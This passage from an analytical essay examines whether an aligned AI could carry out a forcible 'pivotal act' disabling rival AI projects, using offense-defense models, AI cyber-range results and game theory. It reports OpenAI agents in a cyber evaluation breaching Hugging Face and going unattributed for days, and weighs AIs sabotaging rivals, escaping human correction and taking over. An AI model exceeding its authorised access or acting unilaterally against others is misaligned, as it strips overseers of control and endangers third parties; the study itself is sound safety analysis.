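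If speed makes an aligned leader safer from its followers, the leader has less need to carry out a pivotal act against them for its own protection. But a follower that couldn't defeat the leader could still harm everyone else, and the act is meant to prevent that. The leader would have to defend the whole world, which is much harder than defending only itself.

An aligned system may also be slower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention an "alignment tax", meaning that the extra constraints that keep a system aligned make it slightly less capable. Suppose an attack takes 10 days, defence takes 4 and the lag is 8. The attack succeeds because the defence isn't ready until day 12. If alignment adds 25% to the attack time, the attack takes 12.5 days and fails. If the aligned system also needs ten more days before anyone can use it, it loses its eight-day lead and falls two days behind its rival.

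### Whether the lag shrinks too

How much AI shortens the second actor's lag depends on why that actor is behind. If it has the same research left to do, and its own AI speeds that research up as much as the leader's did, the lag shrinks in proportion. If it is waiting for chips or a data centre, faster thinking barely shortens the lag. A rival that steals or copies the leader's system could close the gap almost at once.

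The leader can still stay ahead when the lag has a mixture of causes. Suppose 10 of the 15 days of lag are research and 5 are waiting for hardware. If everything except the hardware becomes ten times faster, the lag falls to 6 days. That is still more than 2.7 days, so the attack succeeds.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect lags to be shorter when more projects compete, because the extra projects fill in the gaps between levels of capability. Sudden jumps in capability could make lags longer. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks several powerful AIs are more likely to coexist than one is to dominate, partly because the gaps between competitors are narrow. If he is right about the gaps, a laboratory that wants to carry out a pivotal act can't assume that acceleration will help it much.

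A rival that stays the same number of months behind can also fall much further behind in capability when progress speeds up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the example of a project that is six months ahead of another. Each takes nine months to get from human level to a point he calls the crossover, then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence at month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

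In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, any completed defence works, however much more capable the attacker is. That seems wrong for real defences. If a much smarter attacker can defeat a defence that the follower finished on time, the model's inequality understates the leader's advantage.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Speed also lets each side do more before a given date. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in some kinds of conflict, equal increases in investment by attackers and defenders help attackers at first and defenders later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

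Their cybersecurity example concerns zero days, flaws in software that attackers can exploit because its developers and users don't know about them. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each side finds a random selection of them. The attacker searches hard enough to find A of them and the defender hard enough to find D, neither more than N. A flaw helps the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

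**A × (N − D)/N**

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 useful flaws, because the two sides will probably have found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The number falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten.

Their model of a ground invasion works similarly. An attacker can concentrate its troops at a few points along a border, while the defender has to cover all of it. As both armies grow, more attackers break through at first. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place, and the defender eventually has enough everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They think the defenders would plausibly have done notably better in the 1940 campaign if both sides had had twice the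 resources.

Missile defence is an exception. If each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping the incoming missile it is aimed at, about two get through when both sides fire ten, and about twenty when both fire a hundred. The defender can't easily fill the air around a ship with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

The table gives results from the three models when both sides invest equally. The units differ between columns, so only the direction of change within a column matters. The invasion column uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's parameters of ten points of attack and a two-to-one advantage needed to break through. The missile column assumes every missile that isn't stopped hits its target.

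| Investment by each side | Useful software flaws | Force that breaks through | Missiles that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce the shift from offence to defence. A point that the defender covers fully must be safe. The defender must be able to cover every point eventually. At lower levels of investment, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit. And the attack must fail if it is stopped at every point, but achieve something if it gets through at even one.

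The second condition is the hardest to be sure of. The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, so its optimistic outcome applies to real systems only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them. A forum commenter who simulated cyberattacks also found that the result depended on the number of places to search. When that number was unlimited, multiplying both sides' budgets helped only the attacker, because the defender almost never checked the places where the attacker was looking. He warned that the simulation was simple and might contain bugs.

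An aligned system planning a strike could therefore find rivals' computers either easier or harder to break into as AI on both sides becomes more capable. Even a big lead helps little if the rival has already found nearly all the flaws. In the ten-flaw example, an attacker that searches twice as hard as the defender can expect 4.2 useful flaws when the defender has found three, and only one when the defender has found nine. But reaching that level next month would not protect the rival from a strike today.

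Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. If so, a laboratory attacking a rival that runs a similar AI might find that the rival has already repaired many of the flaws the attacker planned to use. These models include no measurements of how quickly people find and repair flaws in practice.

People also use "offence-dominant" in two senses that the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished in 1978. It can mean that a given amount of money or effort achieves more in attack than in defence, or that whoever moves first gains an advantage. If two duellists spend the same amount on identical pistols, the one who fires first still probably wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe study the value of investment, while the Lag-Attack-Defense model is mostly about timing, so evidence for offence dominance in one sense is not necessarily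 evidence for it in the other.

A shift toward defence does not make the world steadily safer either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage. A strong offensive advantage is worse because war is likely, although the wars tend to be short and cheap. An intermediate offensive advantage is worst, because states need expensive arms to deter one another and their wars are large. If AI gradually moved a contest from offence to defence, the contest might pass through that intermediate range.

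### When a pre-emptive act would be necessary

A forum essay written in response to *AGI Ruin* sets out when an act of this kind would be needed at all. Its answer has the form "(A or B) and C". Pre-emption is necessary if some form of conflict between powerful AIs

- (A) favours the attacker, or
- (B) favours the more intelligent side over the better-equipped one,

and if, in addition, (C) someone can prepare for it cheaply or quietly.

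The essay illustrates B with two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one scoring 150 on some scale of intelligence and the other 100. The question is how many extra drones the weaker AI would need to make the fight even. If it needed only a tenth more, ordinary forces could contain a smarter enemy. If it needed a hundred times as many, even a slightly smarter system would be extremely dangerous.

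Nuclear weapons show why C matters. They satisfy A, since the main protection against them is the threat of retaliation, but they are hard to make because uranium is scarce and the development process is complicated. That difficulty has helped other countries limit their spread to about nine states. If anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with household materials, a ban would have little chance of working. The essay concludes that when a weapon meets A or B and is cheap to make, there is little to do except stop people from developing it.

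The author then argues that the conditions will probably be met, because an attacker chooses where to fight. Defence might be easier in nine forms of conflict out of ten, but a capable attacker will choose the tenth. New technology also keeps changing which forms are available. Even if defence has the advantage when the first AIs able to do science and engineering appear, the next generation might arrive within months and change the balance again.

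If there are ten forms of conflict, and each has an independent 10% chance of favouring the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 65%. But an advantage in one area may not decide the whole conflict. Germany lost the First World War even though its submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping. If only one in five such advantages is decisive, the chance of at least one decisive advantage falls to 18%.

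A reader of the essay objected that, by this reasoning, Russia should have demolished Ukraine easily because it could choose among many ways of attacking, but in practice it couldn't. The author replied that aggressors usually want to take over a country, not annihilate it, and that Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy Ukraine. He also suspected that people mostly remember balanced conflicts, since one-sided ones end quickly or never begin. He remained unsure how much the objection mattered.

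The reply is more convincing for a hostile AI than for a pivotal act. An AI that wanted to eliminate all future competitors might well fight without limits. An aligned AI would try to shut down certain projects while leaving the surrounding country intact, so its aims would be limited, like those of most past aggressors. Russia's failure in Ukraine is therefore more relevant to whether a pivotal act would work than to whether a hostile AI is a real threat.

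History is a poor guide to the offense-defense balance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* responds to an argument, based partly on a graph of deaths in conflict, that the balance has been stable over time. It grants that the lack of a long-run trend hints at some kind of stability, but objects that conflict deaths don't measure the balance. For example, few people would die in a world where attacking was easy but everyone feared retaliation.

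Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, reaches a conclusion close to the forum essay's. He argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attacking may be easier than defending, and because the good AGIs may lack resources or enough human trust to be allowed to act. He doubts that better cybersecurity or international coordination would solve this. The remaining options he considers are extreme, and include forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building a massive defence system, and letting friendly AGIs defend people without remaining open to human correction.

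Even if all this is right, it shows only that an act would be useful. The weakest-front argument applies to an attacker that can use any form of conflict, and an aligned system can't. A cheap weapon that kills people indiscriminately would be useless to it. It needs a method that reaches the dangerous projects and does little other harm, and there may be no such method even if there are many easy ways to attack.

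One commenter suggested that a friendly AGI might wait to act until it can recognise another AGI as hostile, rather than acting before any hostile AGI exists. It would still have to act before the hostile AGI had the resources to do much damage. This would spare harmless projects, but it depends on telling them apart from hostile ones quickly enough. If all sides were speeding up, the friendly AGI would presumably have less time to do this.

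### Does chaos limit both sides equally?

Nobody seems to have studied whether chaos hinders attackers or defenders more, so this part is inference. An attacker and a defender who measure a system equally well and want to predict the same thing about it have the same predictability horizon.

Attackers and defenders often need to predict different things. Someone who wants to stop a watch can hit it almost anywhere, while someone who wants to keep it running has to know which part is about to fail. There are far more ways to break a system than to preserve it, so an attacker can usually tolerate larger errors in prediction.

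In the horizon formula, a greater tolerance for error means a larger Δ. Suppose both sides start with an error of 0.01, and the defender can tolerate an error of 1 while the attacker can tolerate an error of 100. Their horizons are then ln(100) and ln(10,000), or about 4.6 and 9.2 Lyapunov times. The attacker can plan twice as far ahead, provided the formula still holds for errors that large.

An attacker also chooses when to begin. If the right conditions occur one day in ten, it can wait for a one-day forecast of them, while the defender has to be ready every day. The attacker can choose the place too, and mislead the defender about it. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe how a long Allied deception campaign before the Normandy landings forced Germany to spread its troops among many possible landing sites. Even with this advantage, the Allies struggled and suffered several times as many casualties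 as the defenders.

Defenders can reduce their need for forecasts in other ways. A laboratory with five backup copies of its system doesn't have to predict which of them an attack will miss. If each copy independently has a 20% chance of surviving, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. The laboratory can also move the copies at random, like the patrol with the randomised route. An attacker can randomise its timing too, but it still has to find its targets.

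A pivotal act combines the attacker's task with the defender's. It has to disable AI projects, which may need little precision, while preserving power supplies, hospitals and peace between nuclear states, which needs a great deal. An aligned AI can therefore plan the whole act only as far ahead as it can predict the outcomes that need the most precision. A hostile system with the same knowledge could plan much further ahead if it had no need to limit other damage.

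### The asymmetries that speed leaves in place

The Lag-Attack-Defense model treats attack and defence as two tasks that differ only in how long they take. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine advantages that defenders have in cyber conflict:

- They decide how their own systems are laid out.
- They can make those systems resilient.
- They can observe their own networks.
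- They can set aside resources on the spot.
- Attackers must get through every layer of defence.
- There are more defenders than attackers.
- Attacks take time.
- Attacking risks escalation.
- People regard attackers as illegitimate.

In a forcible act, the aligned system is the attacker, so all nine count against it.

AI would probably weaken some of these advantages more than others. Faster planning shortens attacks without making them legitimate, and it may increase the risk of escalation if a government has only minutes to work out what is happening.

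Some security writers argue that an intruder must stay hidden through a whole operation, because the defender needs to notice only one sign of it. This reverses the common saying that defenders must succeed every time and attackers only once. If an operation has 40 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of finishing unnoticed is about 67%. A pivotal act would need many more steps than an ordinary intrusion because it would have to reach several organisations in several countries.

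A hostile AI also needs only one decisive success, while an aligned system may have to beat every rival. In the example of five rivals, the aligned system has a 41% chance of failing to beat at least one, and any project that escapes might go on to build a hostile system, which could defeat the purpose of the act.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that defensive AI also has to work within legal limits that hostile AI can ignore, and that the whole defence may collapse if hostile AI wins in one area that is enough for takeover. It recommends several overlapping layers of defence, so that one layer covers the gaps in another, but concludes that the overall balance is uncertain. It adds that an existential threat could remain in a world with many AIs even if researchers solved alignment. An aligned system that carried out sabotage would escape some of these legal limits,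 but it would give up the lawfulness that might persuade governments to tolerate it.

The table applies these differences to an aligned system that moves first. The last two columns are inferences, and the last one assumes both sides speed up equally.

| Difference | Effect on the aligned system | What equal speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Being ahead | Helps | Helps more, unless the lag shrinks in proportion |
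| Choice of time and target | Helps a little, since it must reach every project before a deadline | Little |
| Number of successes needed | Hurts, because one surviving project may be enough to defeat the act | Little |
| Need to limit harm | Hurts | May hurt more, with less time to notice damage |
| Human review and approval | Hurts whichever side needs more of it | Makes fixed delays matter more |
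| Target's knowledge of its own systems | Hurts | Depends on how much of the system the target can check before the attack |
| Backups and random movement | Hurts | Little, if the copies already exist |
| Legal limits | Hurts, or changes what the act is | Little |
| Risk of escalation | Hurts | May hurt more, with less time for governments to think |

Only the first row clearly improves with speed, and it improves just as much for a hostile system that is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one of them defeats all the others, there is roughly a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If many coexist, about a tenth of them are aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think coexistence is probably safer unless the AGIs fight constantly.

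They therefore recommend making attacks harder to win, which would also make a pivotal act harder. Someone confident that the leading system is aligned could reasonably want the opposite. But that confidence must apply to the system actually in the lead, and a laboratory that slows down to check its system's alignment loses some of the lead that makes speed useful.

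## Check the comparison against measured cyber attacks and repairs

The examples so far used invented attack times, defence times and lags. Cyber conflict is the best source of real ones, because both sides already use AI and computers record when things happen. The Lag-Attack-Defense model is also based on this kind of conflict. In that model, an attack succeeds if it takes less time than the defender's lag and defence time combined.

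Withers (2025) gives a further reason in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). A computer can check whether an attempt to find a flaw in code has worked. That makes AI's progress easy to measure, but it also makes AI easier to train for this work than for most other kinds, so the times measured for cyber work probably underestimate how long other work would take.

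### How quickly attacks happen

When someone publishes a software flaw, attackers can start working out how to exploit it before users have repaired it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in May 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further by 2027. "Days" is vague, but precise enough to compare with repairs that take months.

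The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on longer attacks against simulated networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

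The results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both models beat the trend AISI had estimated in February, a doubling every 4.7 months in the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in the computing used per attempt brought roughly the same gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau.

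AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

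Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test range, and its chief executive said he had expected it to last a lot longer.

Both medians fit within the two-day act used as an example earlier, though GPT-6 Astra's leaves only about five hours to spare.

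### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders and no defensive tools. A model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy is more realistic, but not fully. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of the network's security features for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users, and the models only had to gain control of one part of it.

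Some real networks would be easier to break into. The range's software lacked any repairs issued since the start of September, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the network was at least ten weeks out of date. Many organisations' networks are no more up to date. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the range may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

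Some evidence suggests that evasion is improving more slowly than other attack skills. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while success at evasion rose from 51% to 52%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. A 42.6-hour attack then has about an 11% chance of finishing, a 15.4-hour attack 45%, and a 5.3-hour attack 76%. The fast-action reply is therefore right that speed helps a great deal against a team like this. But if the team catches half of all intruders in the first ten minutes, even the fastest of these attacks will usually fail.

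### How quickly repairs happen

The best measurements of automated repair come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final in August 2025. For about 143 hours, seven teams' AI systems searched real open-source software for flaws without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

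The organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They repaired 68% of the planted flaws, or 80% of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for them.

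A repair took 45 minutes on average, and the average cost per task was about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts several kinds of success as tasks, including proving that a flaw exists and correctly assessing someone else's report of one, so $152 is not the average cost of a repair.

The rules encouraged speed. According to Zhang and colleagues, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The rules also penalized mistakes only lightly, so a team whose submissions on a challenge were half wrong lost just 6% of its score on that challenge. A hospital that installed repairs of that quality would suffer more serious harm. However, the systems used AI models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would presumably do better.

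After a repair is written, every organisation that uses the software must install it. An official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the competition, told reporters that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, and other sectors 60 to 90 days. These figures are an official's summary, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an article on the final, so they are best treated as rough. Still, if AI wrote every repair instantly instead of in 45 minutes, a hospital that takes 491 days to patch would save less than an hour.

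The delays have several causes. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that testing takes time and that temporary protections can require commercial decisions as well as technical ones. For example, a factory may have to choose between running a vulnerable machine for another week and stopping production. Some equipment can't receive repairs because its maker no longer supports it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, an NCSC official says organisations will have to replace such equipment or bring it back into support.

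The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. A company that takes 60 days would have to work 120 times faster to meet a 12-hour target.

Repairs go much faster when one organisation controls the whole system. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several advanced models to search a test version of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. One was a previously unknown flaw that would have let intruders impersonate other users. Nobody outside AISI had to approve or install the changes.

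Another way to help defenders is to give them a strong model before attackers have a comparable one, so that they have a chance to find and repair flaws first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies.

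### Putting the times into the comparison

Defenders' head start depends on how soon attackers obtain a similar model. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to trail the best models by four to six months. The Decoder reports a gap of about seven months on The Last Ones. AISI found gaps of six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations, so the head start seems to be getting shorter.

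In the table, a published flaw takes five days to exploit, which is one reading of the NCSC's "days". The lag is zero if attackers and defenders start together, and negative if defenders start 120 days earlier. The fourth row uses the time of the fastest Zero Energy run as a guess at how long an AI attack might take, although breaking into a whole network is a different task from exploiting one published flaw.

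| Situation | Attack time (days) | Lag | Defence time | Lag plus defence | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sectors | 5 | 0 | 60 to 90 | 60 to 90 | Attacker |
| Healthcare | 5 | 0 | 491 | 491 | Attacker |
| Repair within 12 hours | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Defender |
| Repair within 12 hours, very fast attack | 0.22 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Attacker |
| Most sectors, defenders start early | 5 | −120 | 60 to 90 | −60 to −30 | Defender |
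| Healthcare, defenders start early | 5 | −120 | 491 | 371 | Attacker |

Four months of early access would therefore be enough for most sectors, if they used it to repair everything that mattered, but even seven months would not be enough for healthcare. The model also overstates defenders' losses by counting every unrepaired system as lost, when a security team can disconnect the system or catch the intruder before a repair exists.

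AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, and it speeds up writing attacks and repairs. It does much less to speed up testing, approval and replacing old machines, and defenders do most of this work. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, and a repair takes 10 days to write and 60 to install. The attacker finishes 40 days before the defender. If AI makes everything except installation ten times faster, the attack takes 3 days and the repair takes 61, so the attacker finishes 58 days before the defender. To finish first, the defender would have to install the repair in less than two days.

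Early access for defenders gives little protection against a pivotal act, because the laboratory planning one would have a leading AI system itself. The outcome then depends on the lag between leading laboratories, which seems to be short. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first score on The Last Ones in results that AISI published about a month later. One pair of scores is weak evidence, but if the lag is 30 days, an attack that takes 15 hours succeeds in the model however fast the rival's defence is.

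That conclusion leaves out most of the preparation, which counts as attack time. Withers says sophisticated cyber attacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. The 20 hours of human work in The Last Ones is at most 1% of that. If preparing an attack on a real laboratory took three months, and the rival needed 30 days to prepare its defence after a 30-day lag, the attack would come a month too late.

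The act's targets would be AI laboratories, which have skilled staff, control many of their own systems and can use strong models to check them. They could probably install repairs much faster than a hospital, although the ARPA-H figures don't cover laboratories. So defence may be relatively strong at the act's targets and weak at the places it is meant to protect, which was the worst case for the act in the earlier comparison.

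### A timeline from July 2026

It can take days to find out what happened in a cyber attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The evaluation group METR also published its own investigation in August.

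The public therefore heard of the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely culprits a week after it ended. A two-day act could finish within either period. This is evidence for the fast-action reply, at least where opponents want to know who is responsible before they respond.

Opponents don't always need to know who is attacking them before they respond. A company can disconnect its servers without knowing this, and Hugging Face may have noticed the intrusion well before it told the public. Attribution matters more for retaliation, but a government could still retaliate a week later.

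The delay is more troubling for the operators. OpenAI had better access to its agents' records than anyone else, yet it connected them to the attack nine days after it began. Operators that slow would learn of a mistake in a two-day act a week after the act was over, much too late to correct it. They would presumably watch a planned act far more closely than OpenAI watched an evaluation. (The company's later flagship wasn't responsible, since OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the breach.)

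### Why the balance could still go either way

Withers concludes that AI's net effect on cyber attack and defence is "not predetermined". It will differ between tools, and decisions about research, development and release can change it. AI has mostly helped defenders so far, because it lets them monitor more systems and respond in real time. He gives three reasons why this might change, and an aligned system carrying out a pivotal act would benefit more from some of them than from others.

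If the strongest AI is expensive to run, defenders can't afford to use it on every system, while attackers can concentrate on a few. At the median Zero Energy price of $168, checking 10,000 networks would cost $1.68 million, compared with $168 to attack one. But an AI laboratory can easily afford to check its own network many times. Prices also vary widely. The Decoder reports that a long range test cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with a Chinese open-weight model, though the cheaper model isn't as capable as the best ones.

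Withers also expects AI to automate whole attacks. When he wrote in September 2025, AI had only begun to manage long operations by itself, but that description is out of date given the 2026 range results. He thinks the need to plan so far ahead helps explain why cyber attacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Automation could remove much of the planning delay, which would help a pivotal act, but he warns that it would also leave people less able to de-escalate.

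The last reason is that AI systems still make mistakes, and an attacker who doesn't mind harming bystanders loses less from those mistakes than a defender does. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that Withers attributes to Russia, first hit Ukrainian businesses and then spread around the world, causing more than $10 billion in damage. An aligned system has to limit harm to bystanders, so it gets little of this advantage.

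### From one network to every AI project

Twelve successes in twelve runs is too small a sample to show that the model would almost always succeed. A model with a true success rate of only 78% would have about a 5% chance of producing the same record. If a pivotal act required breaking into ten independent networks, each as hard as Zero Energy, that model would have about an 8% chance of succeeding at all ten. Even a model with a 99% success rate would fail on at least one network about one time in ten. The chances in a real operation would not be independent, because the first laboratory to notice an attack could warn the others.

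The act also tends to take longer as the number of attacks grows, because it lasts until the slowest one finishes. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took longer than the 15.4-hour median, so the chance that ten separate attacks all finish within that time is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. For an even chance that all ten are done, the operators would have to wait for the time within which about 93% of runs finish.

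An attacker can avoid this by breaking in beforehand and waiting. According to Withers, US intelligence agencies believe Chinese state hackers have done this in American infrastructure so they can disrupt it in a crisis. But the attacker must then stay hidden for longer, and the US agencies evidently found some of these intrusions.

Stopping a project also takes more than control of its network. The models in Zero Energy finished once they recovered one administrator's credentials. The operators of a pivotal act would have to disable the dangerous system, including any copies on networks they hadn't reached, without damaging anything other people depend on. None of the ranges measures how long that takes.

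Physical acts are even further from these tests. The closest result is on Cooling Tower, an AISI range built around industrial equipment, which the newer Mythos Preview solved in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems and never reached the industrial part. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a commentary arguing that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people can still add something, such as niche skills, insider threats and operations that combine computers with physical systems.

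A model can also attack a simulated network many times in a week, for a few hundred dollars a run, and lose nothing when it fails. Moving equipment or disabling machinery in several countries allows far fewer rehearsals, and each takes as long as the people and vehicles need. Even a 15-hour cyber attack would take longer if a target kept a spare copy of its system on a disconnected drive, because somebody would have to go and find the drive.

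## Ask how rivals respond before the act

Anyone who believes that somebody could shut down every rival project in two days has reason to prepare long before it happens. A laboratory that expects such an attack might keep a spare copy of its system on a disconnected drive, though it might also do this as an ordinary backup. So a plan that is fast enough against today's rivals may fail against rivals who have heard of it, and their preparations may themselves be dangerous.

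### A game about striking first

Nuclear strategists studied this problem in the 1950s. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that prefer peace might attack each other out of fear alone. The later book version, Schelling (1980), begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

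Suppose two laboratories, or two states with AI projects, must each decide whether to hold back or strike, where striking means forcibly disabling the other's project. The table gives invented payoffs for one side, and the other side's are the same.

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 8 | 4 |

Both do best if both hold back. Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − p) on average, and striking is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p. Striking is better when

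4p > 2(1 − p), or **p > 1/3**

Now suppose faster AI makes a surprise attack more effective, so that striking alone pays 9 instead of 8. Striking is then better when

4p > 1 − p, or **p > 1/5**

Neither side has become more hostile, and both still prefer peace, but each now needs less suspicion to justify an attack.

Schelling's general rule compares two mistakes. A side that strikes a rival who would have held back gets 8 instead of 10, a loss of 2. A side that holds back against a rival who strikes gets 0 instead of 4, a loss of 4. A side should strike when the odds that its rival will strike are higher than the first loss divided by the second, which here is 2 to 4, or one chance in three. Speed halves the first loss, which lowers the threshold to 1 to 4, or one chance in five. If striking alone were worth more than 10, each side would strike even if it fully trusted the other.

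Mutual fear doesn't build up gradually between fully rational players, although Schelling expected it to as each side worried about the other's worries. Suppose everyone knows that each side has a 25% chance of striking for some reason other than fear, such as an accident or a reckless official. When striking alone is worth 8, both sides hold back because 25% is below the threshold for striking, and each can expect about 7.4, allowing for the accidents. When striking alone is worth 9, the threshold falls below 25%, so both strike at once and get 4.

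Only one side has to become faster for this to happen. The faster side strikes because 25% is above its new threshold of 20%. The slower side can work this out, so it strikes too. The faster side would therefore be better off if it could visibly give up its extra speed. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they can't do business. A nuclear power can move its bombers away from the border, but it is much harder to see how an AI developer could prove that its system can no longer attack quickly.

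Fear builds up gradually once the two sides depend on imperfect warnings. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. A side that feels more threatened will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and will also accept weaker evidence.

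Suppose each side has a 3% chance of striking by mistake, plus half the chance it thinks the other side has of striking. Both chances settle at 0.03/(1 − 0.5), or 6%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 30%. That is still below the original threshold of one third, but well above the one-fifth threshold for a faster strike. Speed probably makes both problems worse, because it also leaves less time to check whether an alarm is real.

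In principle the two sides could agree to be less easily alarmed. Schelling gives the example of two armed watchmen in the same dark building, who would both be safer if each were a little slower to shoot. But nobody can easily check such a promise, because a government or laboratory decides internally how long to wait before it believes an alarm.

The game simplifies a great deal. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI projects, and the table gives a laboratory that fears a rival only two choices, to strike or do nothing. A real laboratory can also warn its government, sue or publish what it knows.

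### What the intention alone does

In 2022, a critic argued without any game theory that AI developers should not plan forcible acts. The critic predicted that the intention alone to shut down every other project would do harm years before anyone could carry it out. Staff would treat neighbouring institutions as adversaries, which would make cooperation difficult. As the team grew, new employees would disagree with the plan and colleagues would begin to distrust one another. If the team obtained a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use that system before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves.

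The critic also expected other companies to learn of the intention, for instance when staff changed jobs, and to fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would then race harder and take more risks. In the game, a leaked plan increases p and the speed of the planned act lowers the threshold, so the two effects reinforce each other.

Keeping the plan secret would avoid some of this, but perhaps not for long. Suppose 50 people know about it, and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing it. Over the 18 months of preparation in the earlier example, the chance that nobody reveals it is 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47%.

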